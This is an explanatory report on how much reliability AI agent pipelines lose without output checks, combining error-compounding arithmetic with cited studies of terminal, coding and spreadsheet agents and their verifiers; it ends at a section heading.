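# Single-pass AI agent pipelines: how much reliability is lost when nothing checks the output

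## What a single-pass pipeline is and how to calculate what a check is worth

A single-pass pipeline is a fixed sequence of language model calls whose final output is delivered without a separate step to test it. Companies use such pipelines to summarise documents, label data and draft reports. They are cheap and easy to build because the output of each call simply becomes the input of the next. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) calls this pattern prompt chaining and distinguishes it from the evaluator-optimiser loop, in which one component critiques another's output and sends it back for revision.

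Suppose a firm wants a weekly brief on its competitors. A program retrieves twenty news articles and company filings, a language model summarises each one, another call turns the summaries into a two-page report, and a script emails the report to the managers. Now suppose one summary gives last year's revenue as this year's. The call that writes the report receives the summary but not the filing, so nothing in its input contradicts the figure, and the error reaches the managers in a fluent report.

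The pipeline had no check, because no step compared the figure with the filing. It also had no revision, because it could not go back and correct the faulty summary even if a check had found the error. Finally, it had no memory update. It keeps no record of the mistake, so a filing with the same layout can cause the same error next week. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes such a system as having "no checkpoint between deciding an answer and committing to it".

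A pipeline is single-pass if nothing examines the model's answer once it exists, even if the model rechecks its work before answering. Many reasoning models do recheck their work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and each step is right with probability $p$. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and the final result is right only when every step is right, the chain succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$ and $n = 10$, that is about 60%, so the chain fails about 40% of the time even though each step fails only 5% of the time.

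*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same law in terms of the error rate $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ and adds the bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For small error rates the two sides are close, so reliability depends roughly on the product of error rate and length. Halving the error rate therefore allows a chain about twice as long at the same reliability. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

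### What a check changes

Four rates describe a check that runs after every step. The catch rate $c$ is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, and the fix rate $r$ is the share of those flagged outputs that a repair corrects. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of correct outputs that the check flags by mistake, and the breakage rate $b$ is the share of these false alarms that a repair makes wrong.

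A step can end up right in two ways. Either it was right to begin with and survived the check, which has probability $p(1-fb)$, or it was wrong and the check led to a successful repair, which has probability $(1-p)cr$. Dastidar adds the two:

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)cr$$

The chain then succeeds with probability $(p')^n$. The check changes each step's success probability by $p' - p = (1-p)cr - pfb$, so it helps only if $(1-p)cr$ is greater than $pfb$.

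Because $c$ and $r$ are multiplied together, catching an error is worth nothing if no repair follows. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models use tools and pass work to one another. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of those runs, but no response removed the error. The sample can't be used to estimate $r$, because including only failed runs makes successful repairs scarce by construction, but it does show that flagging an error can leave the outcome unchanged.

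Here is the ten-step chain again, with four different checks after each step.

| Check after each step | $cr$ | $fb$ | $p'$ | Ten steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.950 | 60% |
| Weak, harmless | 0.15 | 0 | 0.958 | 65% |
| Strong, harmless | 0.60 | 0 | 0.980 | 82% |
| Weak, some harm | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.934 | 50% |
| Strong, some harm | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.956 | 64% |

The weak check resembles one that Dastidar measured on a spreadsheet agent, with $c \approx 0.20$ and $r \approx 0.75$, which gives $cr = 0.15$. With no false alarms, it raises the chain's success rate by five percentage points. If it also spoils 2.5% of correct steps, the chain does worse than with no check, because the check repairs 0.75 steps per hundred and breaks about 2.4. Spoiling the same share of correct steps also removes most of the strong check's benefit, cutting the chain's success rate from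 82% to 64%.

Dastidar expects a check to be worth more as the chain gets longer, which is true of the ratio between the success rates with and without it. In percentage points, the gain from the weak harmless check peaks at about six when the chain has around 21 steps. It then shrinks, because a long enough chain of steps that each succeed 95% of the time nearly always fails with or without the check.

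A check's value also depends on where it is placed. Applying the weak, slightly harmful check after every step lowered the chain's reliability from 60% to 50%, but applying it once, to the finished output, raises reliability to 64%. The finished output is wrong 40% of the time, so the check has more errors to fix and fewer correct results to break than it does after a single step. This comparison overstates the benefit of the final check because it assumes the same fix rate. The actual rate would probably be lower, since a single repair would have to undo errors from any of the ten steps.

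### The break-even point

Call $cr$ the recovery rate (the share of wrong outputs made right) and $fb$ the harm rate (the share of right outputs made wrong). A check pays only if

$$\frac{\text{recovery rate}}{\text{harm rate}} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the recovery rate only has to exceed the harm rate. At $p = 0.95$, it has to be more than 19 times as large, and at $p = 0.99$, more than 99 times. So the same check can help a mediocre model but become a liability when a better model replaces it.

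Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the same identity and gives two cases that illustrate it. Zhang asked models to revise their own answers with no new information. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B started with 2,921 of 3,270 answers right. Revision repaired 122 of the wrong answers (35.0%) and spoiled 159 of the right ones (5.4%). The recovery rate was 6.4 times the harm rate, below the 8.4 needed to break even at that starting accuracy, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers but spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had started at only 17%.

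The same condition shows how bad a draft must be before it is worth revising. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for questions about financial reports by counting the separate facts that an answer must get right. Revision is worthwhile if the share of missed facts is at least $d/(f+d)$, where $f$ is the recovery rate (the share of missed facts that revision recovers) and $d$ is the damage rate (the share of correct facts that it damages). A generic instruction to check the draft against the evidence and revise it recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones on average, which gives a threshold of 45%. RARR, a method that compares individual claims with the evidence and edits as little as possible, recovered 13.8% and damaged 2.4%, which gives a threshold of about 15%. The paper's own system estimates the share of missed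 facts in each draft and leaves the draft unchanged if the estimate is below the threshold.

Repeating a bad check does not make up for its errors. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models a loop that repairs its output in every round, with a probability $\alpha$ that a repair makes an invalid plan valid and a probability $\beta$ that it makes a valid plan invalid. Over repeated rounds, accuracy moves towards $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, whether it starts above or below that value. For the harmful weak check, with $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.025$, the limit is 86%, so a step that starts at 95% gets worse with repeated repair. Wu and colleagues measured values of $\beta$ as high as 0.94. In a stress test on GSM8K, a rule that stopped repairing once the expected gain turned negative beat five fixed rounds of repair by 60.6 percentage points.

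### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, every error is fatal and the rates stay constant. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and the differences from reality are large enough to matter.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that the independence assumption can fail. It tested agents on chains of requests to simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. If the subtasks were independent, its success rate over twenty of them would be $0.949^{20}$, or about 35%, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Pooled across nineteen models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%, after excluding two groups of tasks that contained whole stretches no model passed.

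Part of that gap comes from the grading. A long chain passes if its final answer, its final state and the few earlier steps that later ones depend on are right, so some intermediate errors don't affect the grade. The other likely cause is that failures cluster, so an agent that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the rest. Wan and colleagues do not separate the two causes. In 169 of the 219 failures on the twenty-step chains, the agent did all the work correctly and then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer. Two of the nine simulated environments accounted for 167 of those 169 failures.

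Clustering of this kind makes $p^n$ too pessimistic. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result that if errors are positively associated, the chance that no step fails is at least the product of the steps' separate chances of success. In the extreme case, ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time and always succeed or fail together have a 95% chance of success, compared with the 60% that $p^n$ gives.

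But an error also makes further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite figures from SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time in general and 57.2% after a failed edit. (Hard tasks probably account for some of this difference, since they produce more failed edits.) *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks of increasing length. A curve of the form $p^n$ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which is decent support for the simple law. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The two patterns are compatible because errors that follow an error occur mostly in runs that have already failed, so they lower the average step accuracy without ruining many more tasks.

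Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task, like a radioactive atom decaying. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026, after later fits of success against task length suggested that the rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether the rate is constant or declining. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces a curve that flattens as if the rate were falling, because agents fail the hard tasks at short lengths but keep succeeding at the easy ones at long lengths.

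Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Zhao analysed run-level data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling rate. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested either that the rate rises within a task or that the time humans take is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty. In the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Current data don't confirm that $p$ is constant, but they don't establish a better alternative, so a constant $p$ remains a working assumption.

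An error does not always make a run fail. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten have not failed. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they suggest that a check that comes a few steps late can still be worth a lot, provided the error has not yet caused something irreversible, such as a payment.

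Finally, a verifier's $c$ and $f$ can change with the model it checks and the context it is given. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models as judges of mathematical solutions and found that the weakest model's errors were easier to catch than those of the two stronger ones, so a catch rate measured on one model's output may not carry over to its successor. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that a record of earlier audits and repairs in a model's input makes it less likely to flag anything, which lowers $f$ and tends to lower $c$ too. The value of adding a second check also depends on how much its misses overlap with those of the first. Two checks that each miss 40% of errors together miss 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues expect checks that read the same inputs to be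 closer to the second case.

### Where the verdict comes from

All four rates depend heavily on the verifier, which can be a program, another model, the model that did the work, or a person.

A program can check work by running it again, testing it or inspecting what it produced. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the analysis of DNA-sequencing data, inspects the files on disk after each step instead of relying on the model's report that the step succeeded. Persuasive prose doesn't affect such checks, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a set of public tests decided whether to accept a model's answer, and a stricter final set determined whether it was correct. Of the accepted answers, 25 of 69 from the model Ornith and 11 of 62 from Gemma were wrong. The public tests rejected no correct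 answer from either model. In the terms used above, $f$ was zero for both models, while $c$ was 61% for Ornith and 84% for Gemma, with the same kind of verifier.

Another language model can judge outputs that no program can check. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks, measuring how much accuracy rises when the solver keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. Verifiers from a different model family gave the largest gains, and the gain shrank as the solver's and verifier's solutions became more similar. What the judge reads also matters. Wang and colleagues cite a study of payment approvals in which, at equal safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

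A model that judges its own answer has no new evidence and the same blind spots. Self-verification brought minimal gains for the recent reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' comparison. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested self-verification on questions about medical images, found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer under review was wrong than when it was right, so the models mostly approved what they reviewed. A high approval rate keeps $f$ low, which looks reassuring, but it also keeps $c$ low.

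People are still the most common verifiers. Pan and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, surveyed 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Human review is expensive, and its catch rate is well below one. Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks could not have exposed them.

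## Command-line agents stopped at their first complete solution

Command-line agents rarely submit their first complete solution. They run it, look at the output and often change something. The first solution is therefore roughly what an agent would deliver without checking. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) graded the first and final solutions of ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. On average, 31.9% of the first solutions were correct, compared with 57.3% of the final ones.

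### How the first solution was found and graded

Each agent consisted of a language model and a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to the terminal and returns the output. All ten agents used the same scaffold, Terminus-2, and each attempted every task three times, which gave 2,669 usable runs.

Three language models acted as judges and read the record of each run to find the earliest command after which a complete solution existed. A solution counted as complete if it attempted the whole task, even if it was wrong. The judges also recorded whether the agent then checked the solution, and whether the first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result. A check counted only if the agent obtained outside evidence, for instance by compiling the program or inspecting a file it had produced, so a statement that the work looked correct did not count.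 The judges did not see the official grade.

Luo and colleagues then started a fresh copy of the task's environment, replayed the agent's commands up to the first complete solution, and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result. The replay worked for 98% of the runs they tried. This let them compare the first solution's grade with the result of the agent's own check and with the final solution's grade.

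In one run, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that $n + m = m + n$ in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. It filled in the missing steps and saved the file. The official evaluator graded this first complete solution incorrect, and a pipeline that stopped there would have delivered a proof that does not compile. In this run, the agent next tried to compile the file and got an error message about the base case. It rewrote that step, compiled the file without errors and finished with a correct solution.

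The method's weak point is its reliance on the judges. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judges' labels were right 77% to 87% of the time. All three agreed on the exact position of the first solution in 74% of runs, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. If the judges place the first solution too early, the replay grades unfinished work. If they place it too late, the replay includes some of the repairs.

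### What the agents' checks caught

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of runs (98.05% to 100% across models). The checks detected 61.43% of wrong solutions (48.9% to 71.5%), and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected (23.7% to 75.7%). When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time (85.5% to 98.7%), but solutions that passed were right only 51.52% of the time (29.8% to 67.3%). Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points after the first complete solution (14.6 to 36.5).

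Six of the ten models cover the extremes of most of these ranges:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 43.9% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
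| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |

At the average rates, the checks would detect about 61 of 100 wrong first solutions and miss the other 39. The agents would repair about 30 of the 61 and leave 31 wrong despite having seen evidence of an error. About 70 of the 100 would therefore remain wrong, with failed repairs accounting for almost as many of them as missed errors.

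But accuracy rises by more than this count can explain. When 68% of first solutions are wrong, a gain of 25.4 points means that about 37 of every 100 wrong solutions end up right, after subtracting any right ones that the agents spoiled. The count is lower because "detected" covers only the first round of checks, before any repair, and an agent whose first check passes may find the error in a later one. The difference is much bigger for GPT-5.5. Detection in the first round followed by repair accounts for about 37 of every 100 wrong solutions, while the net gain is about 58. (The initial accuracy appears to cover only replayed runs and the final accuracy covers all runs, but Luo and colleagues replayed 262 of GPT-5.5's 267 runs, so this can't explain much of the difference.) The 61% catch rate therefore understates how many errors the strongest agents eventually catch.

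The stronger models detected fewer of their errors in the first round but repaired far more of those they detected. Their mistakes are probably subtler, which fits the finding in *Hard2Verify* that a weaker model's errors are easier to catch. Luo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between a model's repair rate and its final accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the importance of repair than the high correlation suggests, because a model that is good at solving tasks will also be good at repairing its errors.

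### Why a pass means so little

A solution that passes the agents' checks is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because most first solutions are wrong. The checks pass 90% of correct solutions and detect most wrong ones. But out of 100 first solutions, about 32 are right and 68 are wrong, and the checks pass 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones. Only a little over half of the 55 solutions that pass are therefore right, which is close to the 51.52% that Luo and colleagues measured.

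In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by the share of right solutions that pass, divided by the share of wrong solutions that pass:

$$\frac{0.90}{0.39} \approx 2.3$$

If 80 of the 100 solutions had been right at the start, the same checks would have passed 72 right ones and about 8 wrong ones, so a solution that passed would have had a 90% chance of being right. That chance depends largely on how often the agent's solutions were right before any checking.

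The same arithmetic makes the error signals look more reliable than they are, because most of the solutions were wrong. The checks flag about 42 of the 68 wrong solutions and 3 of the 32 right ones, so 93% of the alarms are correct. If 80 of 100 solutions were right, the same checks would flag about 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones, and only 60% of the alarms would be correct. A team that uses such a check on a more accurate agent should expect more of its passes to be correct, but also a larger share of its alarms to be false.

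On tasks this hard, checking is worthwhile even if it makes some correct solutions wrong. At an initial accuracy of 32%, a check raises overall accuracy as long as its recovery rate is more than about half its harm rate.

### Would an agent without checks lose 25 points?

The replay gives a good estimate of what these agents would have scored if they had submitted their first complete solution. It is a less reliable estimate for an agent built to work without checks, which could score higher or lower.

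By the time the agents had a complete solution, they had already run commands, read error messages and looked at the files they were working with. A pipeline that writes its answer in one go gets none of this feedback, so it would probably score below 32%.

On the other hand, an agent that expects to test its work has little reason to get the first version right. GLM-5.2 planned from the start to compile its Coq proof after editing it. If it had known the first version was final, it might have worked through the base case more carefully. The judges' rules make this problem worse by counting a complete attempt as the first solution even if the agent calls it preliminary. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from finishing a rough draft.

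A different scaffold might also produce less checking and a smaller gain. Luo and colleagues note that the basic prompt of Terminus-2 has no instruction to test the work, and they attribute the near-universal checking to the models' habits. That is plausible, but the scaffold requires an analysis, a plan and more commands at every turn, which makes it easy to look at the work again. The judges' instructions also exclude "confirmation prompts" as checks, which suggests that the scaffold has agents confirm before they finish.

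A training experiment in the same paper shows that the first solution and the checking are hard to separate. Luo and colleagues had three Qwen3.5 models write first solutions, which GLM-5.2 then checked and repaired. They trained each Qwen model only on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. Final accuracy on TerminalBench 2.1 rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On average, the gain made after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. The first solutions also became 5.5 points more accurate, although the training had not targeted them.

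A more direct test is to tell agents in advance that they cannot run their code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. They compared unrestricted agents with agents told not to run the project's tests or scripts, in an environment without the project's dependencies. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, solved 69.75% of the tasks when unrestricted and 68.5% under the restrictions. The 1.25-point difference was not statistically significant. Under the restrictions, Claude Code also used 56–62% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and took about half the time.

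Claude Code occasionally ran tests anyway, so Lin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the relevant commands blocked. It solved 63 of 100 tasks, against 67 without restrictions. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from running tests. Only one of the six agent-benchmark comparisons was precise enough to exclude a difference of five points. The models may also have seen the bugs and their fixes in training, since both are public. Lin and colleagues found the same result with an older open model whose training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of the benchmark. This only partly addresses the concern, because the fixes are older than the benchmark.

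Even with these reservations, a loss of one to four points is much smaller than 25. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. A capable model can often see what is wrong with a function by reading it, and the commercial agents finished 54–66% of the bug fixes in a single edit, with or without execution. Reading helps less when the task is to get a service running or a proof to compile, because success depends on how other software responds. The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment also knew about the restriction from the start and could still reread and revise their code, so they were not single-pass pipelines either. Luo and colleagues did not run a TerminalBench experiment in which agents knew their first complete solution would be final. Their 25 points therefore measure how much the agents gained by continuing after that solution, which may differ a lot from what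 they would lose if they had to plan for a single attempt.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Execution helped so little partly because the agents' own tests missed the errors. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. Among the failures where the agent had tested its patch, its tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex before the patch failed the official tests.

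In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents solve more tasks when they write new tests. Under the normal prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%. The models differ in many other ways that could affect their success rates, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt for four models and reran the same 500 tasks.

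| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because, with the new prompt, it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. Both models that were told not to write tests did slightly worse, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that agents do equally well without new tests. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly,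 so the experiment measures the value of new test files rather than the value of checking in general.

The contents of the test files help to explain why they add so little. In the attempts where Claude Opus 4.5 went on to solve the task, its test files had about 20 statements per task that print a value and only 5 that check a condition. Printed values are useful for understanding a program, but the model still has to notice when one is wrong, and it may still have the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

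A test that gives a verdict can still be wrong or too weak. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of generated tests as correct if it reproduces the bug, passes once the reference fix is in place and does not break on behaviour that should stay the same. Plain prompting produced correct tests in 13% of cases, and the paper's method raised this to between 23% and 46%. A test can also meet the usual standard of failing on the buggy code and passing on the fixed code, yet still accept wrong fixes. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) looks for this weakness by making small changes to the current fix and comparing which changed versions the new test and an earlier test accept. If the new test accepts versions that the earlier one rejects, it is more lenient in some respect.

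*REAgent* nevertheless concludes that imperfect tests can substantially improve results. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who studied agents with several sources of feedback and added or removed only one. Generated tests are central to how REAgent works, so they can affect its results more.

### Verifiers written before anyone attempts the task

An agent that tests its own patch writes the test after seeing the patch. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent instead writes the verifier first, for tasks that have no official one. The agent gets the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution and no attempt to judge. It also gets nine principles for writing verifiers and a description of the evidence the verifier will be able to read. When that evidence includes the record of an attempt, the system adds a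 library of domain rules that may be missing from the task description.

Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting verifiers on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark that Luo and colleagues used. Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of damaged solutions that the official tests also reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Seven ordinary coding tools with the same model accepted between 30% and 42%, partly because they often failed to produce a working verifier. Veritas left only 7 of 189 attempts without a verdict, so its low acceptance rate comes mostly from rejecting correct work.

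This is the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found. The agents' own checks passed 90% of correct solutions but also 39% of wrong ones, probably because an agent checks for the same properties it wrote the solution to have, so even a wrong solution tends to have them. Someone who writes a verifier in advance has to guess what form a correct solution will take. On one Terminal-Bench task, verifiers written with two other models required an exact answer that was only a guess, so they rejected the reference solution.

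In a verifier loop, Veritas's strict verifiers would send back more than half of the correct solutions for "repair", and each repair could break something. If an agent produces many attempts and only one has to be good, false rejections matter less, and a pass from Veritas is more informative than a pass from the agents' own checks. It multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about four ($0.45/0.11$), compared with 2.3. This comparison somewhat favors Veritas, because most of the wrong solutions in its test were artificial, such as a file cut short, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

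Official verifiers more often err by accepting flawed solutions. Zhang and colleagues audited the verifiers of six benchmarks by running solutions of known quality through them. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, one verifier accepted a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. The model that grades answers in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, made the opposite error and rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of 500 tasks.

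*Probe to Generate* (2026) found similar gaps in SWE-bench Verified. On 380 of the 500 tasks (76%), a language model could alter the reference fix and still pass the official tests. Some of the altered fixes may be acceptable, so 76% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of tasks that this method shows to have lax tests.

Official tests can accept wrong solutions, which affects studies that treat test results as the truth. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 cut or corrupted versions of the reference solutions. Most of the 44 were still correct, but 10 violated a requirement of the task. If the Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluator has similar gaps, Luo and colleagues' figures for both first and final solutions are somewhat too high, and some of the alarms they counted as false were correct.

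## A spreadsheet agent whose formulas are recalculated before delivery

A command-line agent sees the output of most things it runs, but an agent that edits a spreadsheet usually sees much less because the software it writes with doesn't calculate formulas. Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, added a step that calculates each workbook before delivery. Its chief executive, Dastidar, published an evaluation in July 2026, so this is a vendor's test of its own product. Leni released the records of its runs but not its specially trained models, so outsiders can check the scores but can't rerun the system.

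### Why a wrong cell is invisible to the model that wrote it

A spreadsheet file can store both a cell's formula and the value it last produced. Excel updates both, but AI agents mostly edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that writes only the formula. Its documentation, *Simple usage*, states that openpyxl "never evaluates formula". An agent that reads a formula cell's value gets whatever Excel stored when it last read the sheet, or nothing if the formula is new.

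Suppose the monthly costs are in cells D2 to D13 and the agent writes `=SUM(D2:D12)` as the yearly total, leaving out D13. The formula is valid and the file saves without an error. Until the formula is recalculated, the agent sees no total that might look too low. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build up skills over time, lists missing recalculation as a failure mode.

In Leni's loop, Claude Opus 4.6, a large general model, edits and saves the workbook. LibreOffice, a free office suite, then calculates every formula on the server, and separate code reads the values back from the file. Leni-Cell-S, a small model that Leni trained for this job, checks those values against the task. If it flags a discrepancy, Opus makes a targeted repair and Leni-Cell-S checks again. The loop runs at most twice, and a final recalculation stores a value for every formula in the delivered file.

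Dastidar calls this a deterministic check, but only the recalculation is deterministic. A language model still decides whether the values are what the user asked for.

Recalculating with LibreOffice is now common. Anthropic's *XLSX*, a set of instructions for its Claude models, requires it for any file with formulas, and Willison (2026) found a copy of LibreOffice inside OpenAI's desktop app.

### Where the eleven points come from

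*SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, collects 912 questions from Excel forums. Leni used an expert-reviewed subset of 400, with one attempt per task. An attempt passes only if every cell in the answer region matches the reference file.

| Configuration | Tasks right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 321 | 80.25% |
| Leni's prompt and scaffolding | 359 | 89.75% |
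| The same with the recalculation loop | 365 | 91.25% |

Scaffolding and prompting supply 9.5 of the 11 points, and the loop supplies 1.5, or six rescued tasks.

Dastidar took the 80.25% from the benchmark's public leaderboard and did not rerun the bare model in Leni's set-up, so the 9.5 points reflect every difference between the two set-ups, including any that Leni did not design. The middle configuration already had the model validate its own work, so the 1.5 points measure only what recalculation and a separate verifier add to an agent that checks itself. Because Leni did not test its scaffolding with all checks removed, the study can't measure the full loss of reliability from a single pass.

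The middle score, 89.75%, is exactly six tasks below the final one, and Dastidar counts six repairs in the final run. Two separate runs would rarely differ by exactly the number of repairs, so the 89.75% may be the final run with the repairs taken out. That would make the comparison better than it first appears.

### What the loop caught and what it missed

The loop ran on 397 of the 400 tasks. Leni-Cell-S approved 389 workbooks, of which 357 were right and 32 were wrong. It flagged the other 8, all of which were wrong, and Opus repaired 6 of them.

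The verifier caught 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks (20%), and the loop fixed 6 of those 8 (75%). The verifier raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. Because the counts are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 10% to 35% for the catch rate and about 41% to 93% for the fix rate. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%, but even if every false alarm ruined a correct workbook, the loop would ruin three or four workbooks and fix six.

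Dastidar also reports that 26 tasks entered a second round after the agent had changed its output in the first, and that 22 of them passed. That doesn't fit the counts, which include only 8 flags, and the paper does not explain what prompted the other changes. If some of those changes repaired real errors, the loop helped more than the 1.5 points indicate.

The six rescued workbooks had defects that only calculation could expose. Most were formulas that gave a different result in LibreOffice than Opus had assumed, stored values that didn't match, or formatting problems that appeared after recalculation. Leni has not yet worked out why the verifier missed the other 32, but the yearly total above shows one way it can happen. LibreOffice would add up eleven months without any error, and the verifier would have to detect that December was missing. Anthropic warns its models that a clean recalculation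 "proves your formulas evaluate, not that they are right".

Some of Leni's 32 misses may not be real errors. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reviews the 30 tasks that the company's own agent failed on the same benchmark. The company judged 19 of those answers to be defensible readings of an ambiguous request. One user, for example, asked to delete "blank rows" without saying whether a row with one blank cell counts. If the same share held for Leni, about 20 of its 32 misses would be defensible, and the catch rate for real errors would be nearer 40%. That estimate is probably too generous, because a vendor has an incentive to judge its own answers defensible, and the benchmark's organisers accepted only 4 of the 21 corrections GPT for Work proposed.

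LibreOffice is also an imperfect stand-in for Excel, where most users will open the file. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) describes the benchmark results of an agent built by GRID, a third vendor, which sells a rival calculation engine. GRID reported in November 2026 that LibreOffice matched Excel on 87.4% of more than 100,000 test cases. The cases are deliberately awkward, so the error rate on ordinary workbooks should be far lower. But the recalculation script can miss failures. Anthropic forbids its models to use functions such as FILTER, which return a range of cells, because some versions of LibreOffice fill in only the first cell and the script still reports zero errors.

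### How little six tasks can prove

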